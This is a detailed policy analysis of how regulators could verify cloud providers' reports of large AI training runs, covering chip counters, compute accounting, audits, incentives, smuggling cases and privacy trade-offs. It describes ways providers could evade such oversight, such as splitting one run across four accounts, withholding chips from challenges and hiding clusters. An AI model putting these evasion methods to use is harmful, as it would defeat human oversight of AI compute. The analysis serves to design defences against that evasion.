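The customer's invoice shows the number of chips and days, but not utilisation. In this case, whether the run is reportable depends on utilisation, because the total falls below 10^26 when utilisation is under 32.5 per cent. If the provider reported 32 per cent instead of 34, the total would be 9.8 × 10^25.

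On the provider route, the regulator could ask for telemetry to check the figure, but the provider also collects the telemetry. The regulator could instead assume full utilisation, which would give a ceiling of 3.1 × 10^26 for this run, but this would also flag customers whose real totals were only about a third of the threshold.

Signed operation counters, which H100s don't yet have, would expose the false figure. Over 90 days, each chip's count would rise by about 2.6 × 10^21, and the increases across all 40,000 chips would total 1.05 × 10^26, whatever utilisation the provider reported. On the combined route, the regulator would also have the provider's signature on the false figure.

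Even a correct count of operations can mislead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes the operations a model needs from those the hardware performs. Chips often repeat calculations during training because this can be faster than fetching the stored results from memory. If repetition added 20 per cent, a model that needed 9 × 10^25 operations would produce a count of 1.08 × 10^26, and an honest developer would seem to have failed to file a required report. The rule would have to specify which operations to count.

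Counters can't detect a false statement about the customer. If the provider books the customer's 40,000 chips to four accounts, each account shows 10,000 chips and about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, roughly a quarter of the threshold, with valid signatures and correct counts. Tying the evidence to a customer account, as Google does, wouldn't reveal the split, because the provider assigned the chips to four accounts from the start.

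Only network traffic between the four accounts, or proof that one company owned them all, would reveal that they were running a single job. An honest provider with a deceptive customer could find both kinds of evidence. If the provider invented the accounts itself, the regulator would need inspectors or its own network monitors to get the same evidence.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a regular audit of this kind. The provider would gather its allocation logs and billing records, link them to each customer's unique identifier, and calculate the customer's total operations. The audit would add the four accounts together only if they shared an identifier, so somebody would first have to investigate who owns them. A limit on the computing capacity one customer may hold at any moment would have the same weakness.

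### Collusion

If only the provider lies, an honest developer may expose it by accident. For example, the developer might report a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations when the provider's records show four smaller customers. If the two collude, the developer either reports nothing or files four false declarations that match the provider's records.

Direct reporting would still give the regulator a correct total for the provider's fleet. But a large provider's fleet performs far more than 10^26 operations in 90 days, so the total wouldn't show whether any one job was large. Until chips can prove which other chips they worked with, the direct route can't distinguish one developer's run from four independent ones. The combined route doesn't solve this, because the provider's false signed statement would be consistent with the chip evidence, although an inspector could later test the statement.

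Employees are another source of evidence, and a large run involves many of them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed in the technical paper for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. The GPT-4 figure excludes Microsoft's staff, who ran the computers. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit an office controlled by the verifier, with every visit the same length, so that an employer couldn't tell who had reported something. They doubt that this would work against a small, loyal and closely watched team, and they expect automation to reduce the number of people involved.

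Several chip owners could also collude. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, calculated how collusion would affect physical inspections. In the proposed scheme, each chip saves a fingerprint of part of the model it is training at random times, on average once every ten days. Over 30 days, about 95 per cent of the chips in a run would save at least one. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the developer has to explain how it produced each fingerprint they find.

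For an owner with 100,000 H100s and a threshold of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, Shavit found that about 60 inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a violation within 30 days of it ending. If many owners might each have contributed a few chips, the regulator has to treat them all as one owner. With 10 million chips in total, the same assurance takes about 6,000 inspections a year. A national agency could manage that many, but only if it can inspect every owner.

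The calculation covers only runs at least twice the threshold, because a fingerprint from early in a run doesn't prove that the run later exceeded the threshold. To catch the illustrative run, which barely exceeds 10^26, the regulator would have to look for runs of half that size. By the same formula, this would take about 150 inspections a year at the provider with 100,000 chips.

### Selective disclosure

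Suppose the provider prevents 5,000 of its 100,000 registered chips from answering the regulator. If the regulator challenges 59 chips at random, it has a 95 per cent chance of reaching at least one withheld chip. But if 3 per cent of the other chips fail to respond because of ordinary repairs, a single failure is very weak evidence that the provider is withholding chips.

The regulator can learn more from the share of challenges that go unanswered. Out of 500 challenges, an honest fleet would leave about 15 unanswered, with a standard deviation of about 4, while the dishonest fleet would leave about 39, with a standard deviation of about 6. If the regulator investigated whenever 26 or more went unanswered, it would wrongly suspect an honest provider in less than 1 per cent of tests and miss the dishonest one in less than 1 per cent.

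These odds depend on the regulator knowing the normal repair rate. A provider with poor maintenance would look as if it were withholding chips, and one that was withholding them would escape suspicion if it had convinced the regulator that 8 per cent was normal. Challenging more chips wouldn't fix this, but challenging the same chips again later would help. If most repairs take a week or two, nearly all the broken chips would answer a month later, while the withheld ones still wouldn't.

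A provider would also have to withhold many chips to hide a large run, because 5,000 H100s at 34 per cent utilisation would need almost two years to perform 10^26 operations. Hiding all 40,000 chips in the example, or 40 per cent of the fleet, would leave about 209 of the 500 challenges unanswered. The test is less decisive for a provider with a million chips, where the same 40,000 are only 4 per cent of the fleet and about 34 challenges would be expected to go unanswered.

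On the provider route, the regulator sends no challenges and has to compare the provider's list of chips with the registry. This comparison would reveal a missing chip but not one that the provider falsely listed as idle. On the combined route, the provider would also have to sign an explanation for each silent chip. If it claimed that 39 chips were under repair, an inspector could ask to see them.

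Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous results like these. The regulator could begin by asking for an explanation, then inspect the suspicious part of the fleet more intensively, then demand access to information it wouldn't normally see. In an extreme case, it could order the provider to switch off a cluster during the investigation. Like Shavit, Baker and colleagues would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

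Chips that are missing from the registry cause no silences at all, because the regulator never challenges them.

### Authentic reports and complete reports

A signature shows that a report is authentic, but not that the regulator has received every report. Similarly, genuine statements from three bank accounts don't prove that their owner has no fourth account.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has long checked whether a country's nuclear declarations are correct, meaning that the declared material is as described, and complete, meaning that the country has left nothing out. Baker and colleagues start from this distinction when they set out what a verifier of AI rules would have to check. They divide completeness into two problems: undeclared uses of declared clusters, and undeclared clusters.

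The four-account booking and a secret training run on chips the provider lists as idle both involve false statements about a declared cluster. To catch them, the regulator has to account for everything the cluster did. A warehouse of unregistered chips is an undeclared cluster, which the regulator has to find before it can check what the chips did.

Technical proposals often cover only declared clusters. Petrie and colleagues' guarantee processors could prove that nobody had trained a model above some limit on a particular set of devices, but the proof wouldn't cover devices outside the set. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a gateway to record all traffic in and out of a data centre, explicitly excludes undeclared computing resources from its scope.

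Baker and colleagues argue that a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest check, because a cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. Excellent evidence from registered chips is therefore much less useful if unregistered chips are easy to obtain. Smaller violations on registered and unregistered chips could also add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, for example by setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

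### Looking for unregistered chips

A chip registry gives the regulator a list to challenge, but someone must check that it is complete. The simplest method is stock-keeping. Suppose that, according to the manufacturer's records, it delivered 112,000 chips to the provider, which has since resold 5,000 and scrapped 2,000. The provider should have 105,000. If the registry lists 100,000, the regulator needs to find the other 5,000.

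This works less well for chips that passed through several resellers, and badly for smuggled ones. Baker and colleagues would therefore track chips from the factory until they are destroyed, with inspectors checking the location and owner of a random sample. Chips sold before the scheme began would be hard to trace. Shavit adds that an inspector should compare each chip's built-in serial number with the registry, which would show whether the owner still had the chip or had secretly sold it.

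Owners could declare whole clusters instead of registering individual chips, though Baker and colleagues think that listing each chip makes verification easier.

Electricity records offer a second comparison, but they are better at revealing a separate hidden data centre than extra chips in a known one. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a separate building with 40,000 chips would need 56 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from the power company. But 5,000 extra chips at a site that already has 100,000 would raise demand from 140 to 147 megawatts, and a busier month or hotter weather might explain that 5 per cent increase.

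To find hidden rooms, Baker and colleagues borrow another practice from nuclear inspection, in which inspectors visit a site during construction and compare the building with its plans. To find hidden buildings, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points to infrared images, which can show the heat from an undeclared data centre. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images only as a supplement, because an owner could build underground or disguise the site as another kind of facility. They note that concealing a site in these ways would probably require more contractors, and so more potential witnesses.

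Network records help only after the regulator has found a site. Heavy traffic between a declared cluster and an unfamiliar address might lead inspectors to another cluster, but an isolated cluster would produce no such traffic.

### Accounting for the whole cluster

Once the regulator knows how many chips a cluster has, it can check what they were doing by adding up the compute used by all the declared jobs and comparing the total with what the cluster could have done. A large gap suggests an undeclared job. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting, using the term more broadly than Heim and colleagues do.

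One version uses chip-hours. The 40,000 chips in the example were available for 86.4 million chip-hours. Suppose the provider claims that they spent the whole 90 days on a job of 5 × 10^25 operations. The regulator estimates that an efficient job on this hardware would reach 45 per cent of peak speed:

Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × 0.45)

The declared job explains only about 31 million chip-hours, and the provider would have to explain the other 55 million.

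The same test could make an honest provider look dishonest. If it had declared the full 1.05 × 10^26 operations, the formula would account for about 65 million chip-hours. Nearly a quarter of the cluster's time would seem to be missing because the developer's code ran at 34 per cent of peak instead of 45. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating what each job could realistically achieve, and even helping operators to improve their code. Some uncertainty would remain, so this accounting can detect a large undeclared run but not a small one.

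Another version estimates the number of operations from the chips' electricity use, which is only a rough guide. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) assumes a meter that nobody can falsify and an operator who controls everything else, including the number formats, the clock speeds and how the chips behave when idle. Even with such a meter, the regulator would need other evidence to confirm that the declared job ran, for instance from rerunning part of it.

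A third version checks whether the pattern of power use over time fits the declared job. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) treats this as a statistical test to distinguish a facility running its declared work from one that has replaced answering users' requests with training. The power supplies and distribution equipment between the chips and the meter can distort the pattern.

A sensor closer to the chip avoids much of this distortion. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current in an H200, a close relative of the H100, including cases where training ran during supposedly ordinary use. These experiments are useful, but measuring one chip falls far short of testing a 40,000-chip cluster with a dishonest operator.

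Non-AI workloads complicate all three versions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. Baker and colleagues would also check whether the claimed use is plausible. For example, an AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion on weather simulations would warrant further scrutiny.

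Baker and colleagues propose that the chips also sign a certificate for every job, identifying its code and data. Because a provider might withhold the certificate for a forbidden job, each chip would keep a protected count of the certificates it had issued. If the count was 17 and the regulator had received 16, one would be missing. Each certificate could also record the chip-hours the job had used, and the regulator could compare the total with the cluster's capacity. Existing software can produce a limited version of these certificates, but making them comprehensive and hard to evade is still a research problem.

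None of this arithmetic would expose the four-account booking, because the four declared jobs would cover every chip-hour. The provider and the customer would still have to describe four separate jobs, each supposedly run on 10,000 chips. If the regulator could rerun random parts of those jobs on computers it trusted, it might find that the results didn't match, or that all four accounts had been training the same model. The accounting is therefore much stronger when the regulator also checks that the declared jobs are real.

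### What each route detects

Signed counters are better evidence of how many operations ran than a provider's estimate, and the case for direct reporting is strong wherever the provider doesn't control the chip's design. But to recognise one customer behind several accounts, the regulator needs network and ownership records, which today's chips can't supply. Direct reporting therefore still requires the provider's records and inspectors who can check them.

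A regulator would need the registry, the sales records and the inspections to deal with unregistered chips whichever route it chose, so the problem gives no reason to prefer one route over another. The regulator could start work on all three before deciding.

The calculations don't estimate how often providers would lie, which determines how much the extra checks are worth. Nor do they address whether a government should hold so many records about private companies' computers. The table assumes that chips have signed operation counters and that the regulator has a registry.

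| Risk | Provider route | Direct route | Combined route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | Inspections, or an honest report from the developer, can expose a false figure | Counters expose a false operation count, but not a false customer name | Counters expose a false count and the provider has signed it; a false name still requires network or ownership records |
| Collusion | Detects little unless inspectors obtain network records or an employee speaks up | Gives a correct total for the fleet, but can't show that several accounts share one job | Detects little more than the direct route, but gives inspectors a signed claim to test |
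| Selective disclosure | A comparison with the registry reveals missing chips, but not false claims that chips were idle | Random challenges reveal unusual silence among registered chips; unregistered chips escape | Random challenges work as on the direct route, and the provider must explain each silence; unregistered chips escape |

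## Whether cloud providers would report honestly

No government appears to receive regular reports on training runs from cloud providers, so nobody can yet measure how often the providers would lie. But there is evidence about how much money a provider would have at stake. Pollution auditors and banks also offer a comparison, because they have long had to report on the customers who pay them. Recent chip-smuggling cases include accusations against cloud companies.

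### What a provider could gain

A large provider with no other tie to its customer would gain little from hiding a training run. Renting out 40,000 H100s for 90 days, as in the earlier example, would bring in about $173 million at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour. Amazon's cloud division had sales of $107.6 billion in 2024, so it would be risking prosecution for less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

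Owning a stake in a developer changes a provider's incentives to report honestly. When Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that providers might collude with developers, their examples were Google's in-house data centres, Microsoft's ties to OpenAI and Amazon's ties to Anthropic. Since then the investments have grown, and Microsoft and Amazon have each agreed to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the figures below come from the companies' announcements. The figure for Google's stake comes from court filings obtained by the New York Times, and the figure for the Oracle contract comes from the Wall Street Journal.

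| Provider and developer | Stake or investment | Computing contract |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 27 per cent (October 2025) | $250 billion of additional Azure services |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion (November 2025) | $30 billion of Azure services |
| Amazon and OpenAI | Up to $50 billion (February 2026) | $38 billion over seven years, later expanded by $100 billion over eight |
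| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion (by November 2024) | Amazon is Anthropic's main training provider |
| Google and Anthropic | About 14 per cent (early 2025) | Up to a million of Google's TPU chips |
| Oracle and OpenAI | No stake announced | A reported $300 billion over about five years |

The investment and the cloud contract are often part of the same deal. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission examined three of these partnerships in a January 2025 report and found that developers had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud services. The provider therefore profits from renting out computing power and from any rise in the developer's value.

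A provider that cares only about money will lie if G > p × L, where G is its gain from the lie, p the chance of being caught and L the loss if caught. Suppose L is $3.1 billion, roughly what TD Bank agreed to pay in 2024 over money laundering. If a provider with no stake in the developer stood to gain $500 million by keeping it as a customer, any chance of detection above 16 per cent would deter it. Now suppose hiding the run lets the developer beat a rival to market and adds $10 billion to its value. A provider with a 27 per cent stake in the developer gains $2.7 billion, and the chance of detection must exceed 87 per cent to deter it. The $500 million and the $10 billion are invented, but a fine that would deter an unrelated provider can fail to deter one with a stake of that size.

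The gain from hiding a run also depends on what the government does with the report. If the government only files it, a developer has little reason to hide the run, apart from fear of leaks. But hiding it could be worth billions if the report can delay a model's release by six months. A scheme that works well when it only collects information could therefore become much less reliable once its reports trigger an approval process like the one in the MONITOR Act.

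Google, Meta and SpaceXAI train models in their own data centres, so each would keep the whole gain from a false report.

### What a provider could lose

Knowingly making a materially false statement to a US federal agency is already a crime, with a maximum sentence of five years in most cases. The risk of prison may deter employees who would not be deterred by a fine on the company. A large provider also sells to governments, hospitals and banks, which could switch to a competitor after a conviction. Reputation is a weaker safeguard here than in the DCEA protocol, which treats the data centre as disinterested, but a criminal case would still be expensive for the provider.

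Large providers also have compliance staff. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, made this argument in 2023, when the White House was considering requiring cloud companies to check their customers. Large providers already serve banks, whose auditors demand detailed records. The newsletter mainly warned that new rules would favour the largest companies, and it noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had been promoting such checks.

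A provider that depends on NVIDIA can also lose its supply of chips. NVIDIA has reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). Losing access to new chips could put a neocloud out of business. The US government has similar power over any provider that needs an export licence. Both threats are weaker against Google and Amazon, which can put their own chips in American data centres.

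| Type of company | Gain from hiding a large run | What it could lose | Knowledge of the final user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler, unrelated customer | A tiny share of revenue | Other customers, criminal penalties | Good, except through resellers |
| Hyperscaler with a stake in the customer | Rental and a share of the developer's gain | Other customers, criminal penalties | Good |
| Neocloud | Possibly much of a year's income | Chip supply, export licences | Varies |
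| Reseller | Its margin on the deal | Very little if it is a shell company | Sometimes the only company that knows |
| Developer with its own chips | The whole gain | Criminal penalties, permission to operate | Complete |

Resellers can make even an honest hyperscaler's reports inaccurate. In 2023, Microsoft agreed to pay about $3.3 million to settle apparent violations of US sanctions and export controls involving customers in Russia, Crimea, Iran and elsewhere. It had often sold through other companies without complete information about the end customer. Microsoft found the problem and reported it voluntarily. The case is good evidence both of willingness to report and that a provider's customer list can be wrong for years without anyone there lying.

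### Allegations, charges and convictions over AI chips

The best public evidence of dishonesty in the AI chip trade concerns export controls. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, trade data and company filings to trace three ways restricted NVIDIA chips probably reach China.

Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Traders sent 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. A third route, which C4ADS describes as opaque corporate ownership, involves the cloud company Megaspeed International of Singapore. It imported $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware from 2022 to 2025, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

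C4ADS thinks its figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in the documents it could find. It did not, however, show that Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of hardware went to China. Unclear ownership is a reason to investigate a company, but most companies with unclear owners probably aren't smuggling chips.

According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, Bloomberg's reporting suggested that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported. A chip registry and random challenges are designed to find discrepancies that large.

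Without those tools, the official investigation, which began in 2024, has been slow. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that officials asked NVIDIA for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and that NVIDIA stopped selling to the company the next month. US and Singaporean officials also inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive at the time.

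On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which bars them from buying controlled American technology without a licence. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that Commerce cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had occurred. The listing is an administrative decision, which requires less proof than a criminal conviction. ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) notes that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

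The listing had commercial effects within days. DayOne, a data-centre operator, is ending its contracts with Megaspeed's Speedmatrix unit and has paused its own plans to go public, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). Business partners can therefore react to official suspicion, though here they did so only after the government had acted publicly.

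The criminal cases are further along, but mostly involve people who trade in servers:

- *Convictions.* Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor linked to the server maker Super Micro, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Prosecutors put the value of the diverted technology at about $2.5 billion. In a separate case over about $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, the Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025.
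- *Charges.* A Super Micro co-founder charged in the same case as Sun denies the accusations, as Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports. In Singapore, prosecutors have charged five people with offences connected to false statements made when buying servers. The fifth, a company director, received 41 charges in November over 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Singapore has also charged four companies, as Hsiao (2026), in *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*, reports. The U.S. Department of Justice has announced the indictment in Florida of four people accused of exporting NVIDIA chips to China between September 2023 and November 2025.
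- *Allegations by journalists.* CBS News found that some US companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

Epoch AI counts the Super Micro case as evidence of diversion by cloud companies, but Super Micro makes servers and the buyer was allegedly a pass-through company. In the cases above, no cloud provider was convicted of hiding a customer's computing use.

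Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle are not defendants or blacklisted companies in any of these cases. ChinaTechNews describes one of the seven companies on the November list, apparently Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, which Heim and colleagues count as a hyperscaler. This connection doesn't appear in the other accounts of the listing, so it needs better confirmation. Alibaba itself is not on that list and has not been charged with a crime in these cases.

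The American hyperscalers' absence from chip-smuggling cases is only mildly reassuring, because they have little reason to smuggle chips to China when they can earn far more by renting them out legally. They would have different incentives to hide a training run by a developer they partly own, and no case so far shows how they would respond.

Megaspeed has also shown that an accused company may offer a review by a firm it hires in place of an official inspection. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and to verify its compliance independently, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The law firm may do this well, but Megaspeed chose it and is presumably paying for the work, and experiments have tested how that arrangement affects auditors.

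### The Gujarat audit experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested whether changing who hired and paid these auditors would make them more honest. Working with the state regulator, they studied 473 plants over two years and randomly assigned about half to a new system.

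In the control group, each plant continued to choose and pay its auditor. Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, without telling the auditors in advance which ones they would check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

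Auditors in the control group, who worked under the old system, reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Plants audited under the new system also cut their pollution, by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

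The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants received them all together. A regulator that copied only the random assignment, for example, shouldn't expect the same result.

On the provider route, a cloud company is in a similar position to a Gujarat auditor under the old system. It reports to the government on a customer that chose it, pays it and can move to a competitor. As a remedy, a regulator could randomly assign the auditors who check the providers, and pay them from a levy. A charge of $10 a year per registered chip would raise $1 million a year from a provider with 100,000 chips, a tiny fraction of the cost of the hardware. Randomly assigning AI developers to cloud providers would be impractical, because a developer may spend years adapting its software to one provider's machines.

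It would also be hard to find enough auditors. Gujarat had many qualified firms and hundreds of plants, but few people understand a 40,000-chip cluster, and many of those who do work for the industry. An auditor who hopes for a job at Microsoft has a reason to be lenient even if the government pays the fee. Barring auditors from working for a company soon after they audit it would help, but it would also reduce the number of available auditors.

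Some overseas AI projects already use government-approved outside checkers. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, for example, is the security consultant approved by the US Commerce Department for a supercomputer at KAUST, a Saudi university. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) recommends making this role a regular part of large AI deployments abroad. It discloses the firm's interest in the idea but does not settle the rules on conflicts of interest. Those rules matter because official accreditation did not stop Gujarat's auditors from reporting 7 per cent when the true figure was 59 per cent.

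It is also harder to repeat a measurement of a training run than one of a chimney's emissions, because the run may have ended by the time an auditor arrives. The provider would have to save network logs and job records during the run, in a form that it couldn't later rewrite. Without those records, the auditor could only check whether the provider's account was consistent.

A later experiment in Gujarat by the same four economists, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), shows a weakness of relying on random inspections alone. They doubled the inspection rate for a group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's own inspectors, who chose where to go, had been better at finding the worst polluters. For cloud providers, this suggests using random checks to measure the accuracy of their reports, while leaving inspectors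 free to follow up tips and unusual traffic patterns.

### TD Bank and the customers nobody examined

Banks are the usual model for reporting by cloud providers, but decades of supervision and large compliance departments have not kept all of them from breaking the law. In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, among other offences, and its penalties totalled about $3.1 billion. Three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023.

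TD Bank's main failure was that it didn't monitor most of its transactions. According to the Justice Department, between January 2018 and April 2024 the bank's automated system missed $18.3 trillion of customer activity, or 92 per cent of transactions by volume. Executives had kept the compliance budget nearly flat while the business grew. One network that laundered more than $470 million also bribed employees with more than $57,000 in gift cards to help its transactions go through.

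The TD Bank case weakens the argument that existing compliance staff will keep cloud providers honest. A provider could run its workload classifier on only some regions or products, much as TD Bank skipped whole categories of payment. Every report it sent would be true, and nobody would have to decide to hide a particular customer. A regulator should therefore ask what share of large jobs the provider examined, as well as which ones it found suspicious.

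A large cloud provider might have only about 100 jobs a year big enough to need attention, so the law could realistically require it to examine all of them. A bank, by comparison, can't have a person study every transfer. An auditor could check whether the provider had examined every such job.

On top of the fine, regulators capped the size of TD Bank's US retail business and imposed outside monitors for several years. A similar cap on the number of chips a dishonest provider could operate would probably worry a hyperscaler more than a $3.1 billion fine, which is little more than 1 per cent of the $250 billion that OpenAI promised to spend on Azure.

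### Reporting too much

Heavy penalties for missing a suspicious customer can also make the reports less useful. If a company can be fined for failing to report but never for reporting needlessly, it has an incentive to report whenever it has the slightest doubt. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) shows in a formal model of money laundering that, above a certain level, higher fines make banks send so many reports that the government can no longer tell which ones the banks consider serious.

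American banks seem to have moved some way in this direction. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks and wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 institutions about their work in 2017. They reviewed about 16 million automated alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 per cent of reports. This suggests that many reports had little value, although some of the others may have been useful, since investigators may search old reports without telling the bank.

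A cloud scheme limited to very large jobs could better tolerate defensive reporting. If a provider with 20 reportable runs reported its 100 largest jobs to be safe, a small office could still read every report, but if it reported all 2,000 of its large jobs, only one in 100 would be reportable. The Interconnected newsletter suggests an automatic report whenever an unknown new customer starts using AI chips, which would probably produce many more reports. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations leaves providers less room to report defensively than a rule based on suspicion.

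Frightened companies may also turn customers away. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* (Haslam, 2026) describes the November rule on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres as an interim final rule. The rule requires a licence only above a set amount of computing power. Yet some sellers of NVIDIA chips have reportedly told neoclouds that they will supply nothing if any capacity goes to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). A ban that covers even use below the limit may suit export-control officials, but a domestic regulator wouldn't want providers to refuse every start-up whose paperwork looked unusual.

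### Arrangements that could change providers' behaviour

Re-checks should concentrate on the jobs that a provider did not report, because a hidden run will be among them. The provider with 100 jobs above the size limit has 20 that are reportable. If it reports 19 and hides one, the hidden run is among 81 unreported jobs. An auditor who examines 20 of those at random has a 25 per cent chance of picking it. That is enough to deter the unrelated provider in the earlier calculation, for which the chance had to be above 16 per cent. To deter the provider with a 27 per cent stake, the auditor would have to examine 71 of the 81, so it would make sense to examine them all. At a week per job, two auditors could examine all 81 in less than a year.

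This assumes that an auditor who examines the hidden run will recognise it. A provider that also falsified its network records might fool the auditor, which is a good reason to store those records outside the provider's control when it owns part of the customer. The FTC's findings suggest that the regulator could identify these cases by requiring providers to disclose every investment, revenue share and spending commitment that links them to a large customer. It could then set the level of checking based on those ties.

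Penalties should be as severe for omissions as for false statements, since TD Bank did most of its damage by omission. To limit defensive reporting, the regulator could excuse a provider that examined a job properly and recorded its reasons but made an honest mistake. It could also greatly reduce the penalty for a provider that discovered its own error, as US authorities did for Microsoft in 2023. A senior executive could sign each annual statement listing the jobs the provider had examined, so prosecutors would know whom to question if the statement was false.

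Employees may be the best source of information on deliberate collusion, and rewards seem to matter as well as protection from dismissal. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. The industries differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. But a cloud engineer who reports an employer could lose stock worth more than several years' salary. A reward set as a percentage of the fine might make up for that loss, whereas protection from dismissal does not.

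## Privacy, foreign governments and the cost of each route

Many of the checks that would keep a provider honest, such as stored network logs and repeat audits, also give the government information about companies that have broken no rules. How much the government learns depends on who discards the unneeded data before the report arrives.

### What would end up in government files

NVIDIA's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, shows what continuous reporting from chips could contain. According to NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, a program on each server records the server's host name, its public and private network addresses, the time it last started, and the serial numbers of its GPUs and disks. The program also regularly records each GPU's clock speed, memory use, memory errors and slowdowns from overheating. NVIDIA gives a maintenance reason for each item. For example, serial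 numbers help with warranty claims, and memory readings help show when a job may run out of memory.

In a government database, the same readings could show when a developer started a large run, how often it stalled and when the chips moved on to something else. One reading a minute from 40,000 chips over 90 days would produce 5.2 billion values for each quantity measured. A rival who stole the data could make a good guess at when a new model was coming.

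If the provider reports only exceptions, the raw data stays with a company that already has it, and the government receives files on only a few jobs. Customers must trust the provider to keep the records safe, as they do now, and not to report more than the rule requires. Banks' experience suggests that heavy fines would push providers to report too much.

The chip can also do the filtering. Its firmware could release only a total, or only whether the total had passed an agreed limit, as the guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose would do. A standard cryptographic technique would hide the individual counts even from the regulator. Each pair of chips agrees on a secret random number, which one chip adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose chips A, B and C have counts of 5, 7 and 9. A and B share the number 40, A and C share 15, and B and C share 60.

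- A reports 5 + 40 + 15 = 60
- B reports 7 − 40 + 60 = 27
- C reports 9 − 15 − 60 = −66

The three reports add up to 21, the true total, but none of them reveals a chip's own count. If one chip breaks down before reporting, its random numbers no longer cancel and the sum is meaningless. A cluster of 40,000 chips with 1 per cent out of service would be missing 400 reports, so the scheme would need a way to reconstruct their random numbers. The regulator could still challenge individual chips to see whether they respond, because that requires only an identity and a nonce.

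Customers would then have to trust the firmware to release nothing else, and trust that nobody could quietly widen the report with an update.

| | Provider reports exceptions | Chips report continuously | Chips release an agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government receives | Files on a few jobs | Regular readings from every chip | One number, or a yes or no |
| Who removes the rest | The provider's staff | Nobody, unless the government deletes it | The firmware |
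| Whom customers must trust | The provider | The government and anyone who can get into its systems | Whoever writes and updates the firmware |
| What an investigator would lack | Jobs the provider overlooked or hid | The customer's name | Any detail about how the total arose |

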